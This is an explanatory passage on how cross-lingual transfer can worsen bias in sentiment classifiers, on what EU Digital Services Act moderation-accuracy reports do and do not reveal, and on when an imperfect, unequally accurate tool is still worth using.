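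Training a sentiment classifier on English and using it in other languages can add to the problem. *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez, 2023) compared two kinds of classifier for English, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. One was a single-language model fine-tuned on 200,000 product reviews in that language, and the other was mBERT fine-tuned on about two million English reviews. Both rated sentences from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The test sentences came in pairs, such as "The conversation with him was irritating" and the same sentence with "her", which an unbiased classifier would score the same.

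The classifiers that relied on transfer were usually at least as biased as the single-language ones, and sometimes much more so. The largest increase was in German, where sentences that mentioned an ethnic minority often got the most negative score. Averaged over all pairs, no classifier in any language favoured a minority over the majority. In most cases the bias came from mBERT's multilingual pretraining, but the English reviews were the main source of gender bias in Chinese and of bias against immigrants in Spanish.

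Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues explain what such a bias means in practice. An average difference of 0.12 points is 3% of the four-point range between the lowest and highest scores. This is the same as scoring 12 of every 100 reviews that mention a minority one point lower, or changing three of them from the most positive score to the most negative. A company might tolerate the first kind of error but not the second, and the average doesn't show which one occurred.

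The single-language model also did better than the multilingual one in the 2025 Bengali audit. But few languages have 200,000 labelled reviews, so the less biased approach that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested won't work for most of them. All these experiments used small classifiers, so they don't show how biased current instruction-tuned models are.

These studies also don't show what happened to the people whose texts were analysed. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues write that they can measure bias but can't estimate specific harms without a particular application. Das and colleagues argue that biased scores could distort moderation, and Lia and Roy Dipta make a similar argument about labels that flip between Bengali and English, but neither group examined a real moderation system's decisions.

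### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the law that comes closest to requiring this evidence. It makes platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU report how accurate their automated moderation is in each official EU language. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) added common templates for these reports, and the first large-platform reports to use them cover July to December 2025.

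In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked the reports of eight platforms. The table gives the overall figures for each platform's automated moderation.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | all 24 languages |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | all 24 languages |
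| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 22 languages |
| X | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 7 languages |
| TikTok | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.94 | by country |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | by country |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.0015 | by country |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | none |

Only Facebook and Instagram followed the templates. LinkedIn's entry is uncertain, because Trujillo and colleagues also write that it reported by country. Figures by country are a poor substitute for figures by language, since those for Latvia, for example, would mix posts in Latvian and Russian.

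When rule-breaking posts are rare, a system can miss many of them and still have high accuracy, as Facebook's figures show. Suppose 1,000 posts in a million break the rules. With a recall of 0.52 and a precision of 0.96, the system catches 520, misses 480 and wrongly acts on about 22 others. That is about 502 errors, so its accuracy is 99.95%, which rounds to 1.00. Even if recall fell to 0.10 in one language, accuracy there would still round to 1.00.

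YouTube's recall of 0.0015 would mean that its systems caught fewer than two in every thousand rule-breaking items, but it reported a recall of 0.9996 for advertisements. The platforms probably don't all calculate recall the same way. The figures also cover images, video and every kind of violation, so even accurate reports wouldn't show how many errors came from sentiment analysis.

*The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, by Davy, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, calls the accuracy figures published so far "essentially meaningless". Davy also explains why other published counts can't replace them. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled, to 66.6 million in a quarter, and successful appeals more than doubled.

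Each of those appeals came from a user whose content Meta had wrongly acted against, so the harm is documented. But the appeals concern nudity, not sentiment, and Meta's charts don't separate languages. Successful appeals also undercount mistakes, because many people never appeal, and some groups appeal more than others. If speakers of a small language appeal less often, a platform that measures its mistakes by successful appeals would conclude that it makes fewer mistakes in that language.

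The DSA's breakdown covers only official EU languages, so it also leaves out many languages that people in the EU use every day, such as Russian, Turkish and Arabic. Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė and colleagues measured the lowest scores in Russian, which is widely spoken in the Baltic states.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules on emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, including faces and voices. It bans software that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and treats most other emotion recognition as high-risk. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on banned practices give sentiment analysis of written text as an example that the ban doesn't cover.

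A call centre can't use software that infers an employee's anger from the sound of their voice, but the ban doesn't stop it from running sentiment analysis on a transcript of the call. Other parts of the Act may still apply, for example if the call centre uses the labels to evaluate staff.

### Whether to use an imperfect tool

The best argument for using a weak model is that without it, often nobody reads the messages. Suppose the company's staff have time to read 250 of the 1,000 messages in language B. If they choose at random, they will find about 75 complaints. If they read the 250 that the model flags, they will find 180. The model is much worse in B than in A, but customers in B are still better off with it. The facilitator of the Nairobi health groups can't read every message at once either, and would benefit from a tool that finds some of the distressed ones.

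In this case, a strict rule against unequal accuracy could leave more complaints unanswered. A company that can't make the tool as accurate in language B as in language A might withdraw it for B and go back to reading a quarter of the messages at random.

This argument fails if the model replaces people who used to read everything, because 120 customers then lose a reply they would have received, most of them writing in one language. A weak model can also give the manager false confidence. Its estimate that 25% of customers in language B are unhappy looks as reliable as the one for language A, whereas without the model the manager would know that nobody had measured it.

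Extra human review can reduce the difference if it goes to the language with more missed complaints. Among the unflagged messages, 120 of 750 are complaints in language B (16%), compared with 30 of 695 in language A (4%). An hour spent reading unflagged messages therefore finds almost four times as many missed complaints in B as in A. Dividing the review time equally between the languages would leave more people without an answer than giving more of it to B, even though an equal split looks fair.

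An imperfect tool is hardest to justify in moderation, where a false alarm can remove someone's post. The writer then loses an audience and may have to appeal in a second language, whereas a company whose model flags a complaint by mistake loses only a minute of reading. A platform whose model is weak in some language could use it to choose which posts a speaker of that language reads first, and let that person decide what to remove.
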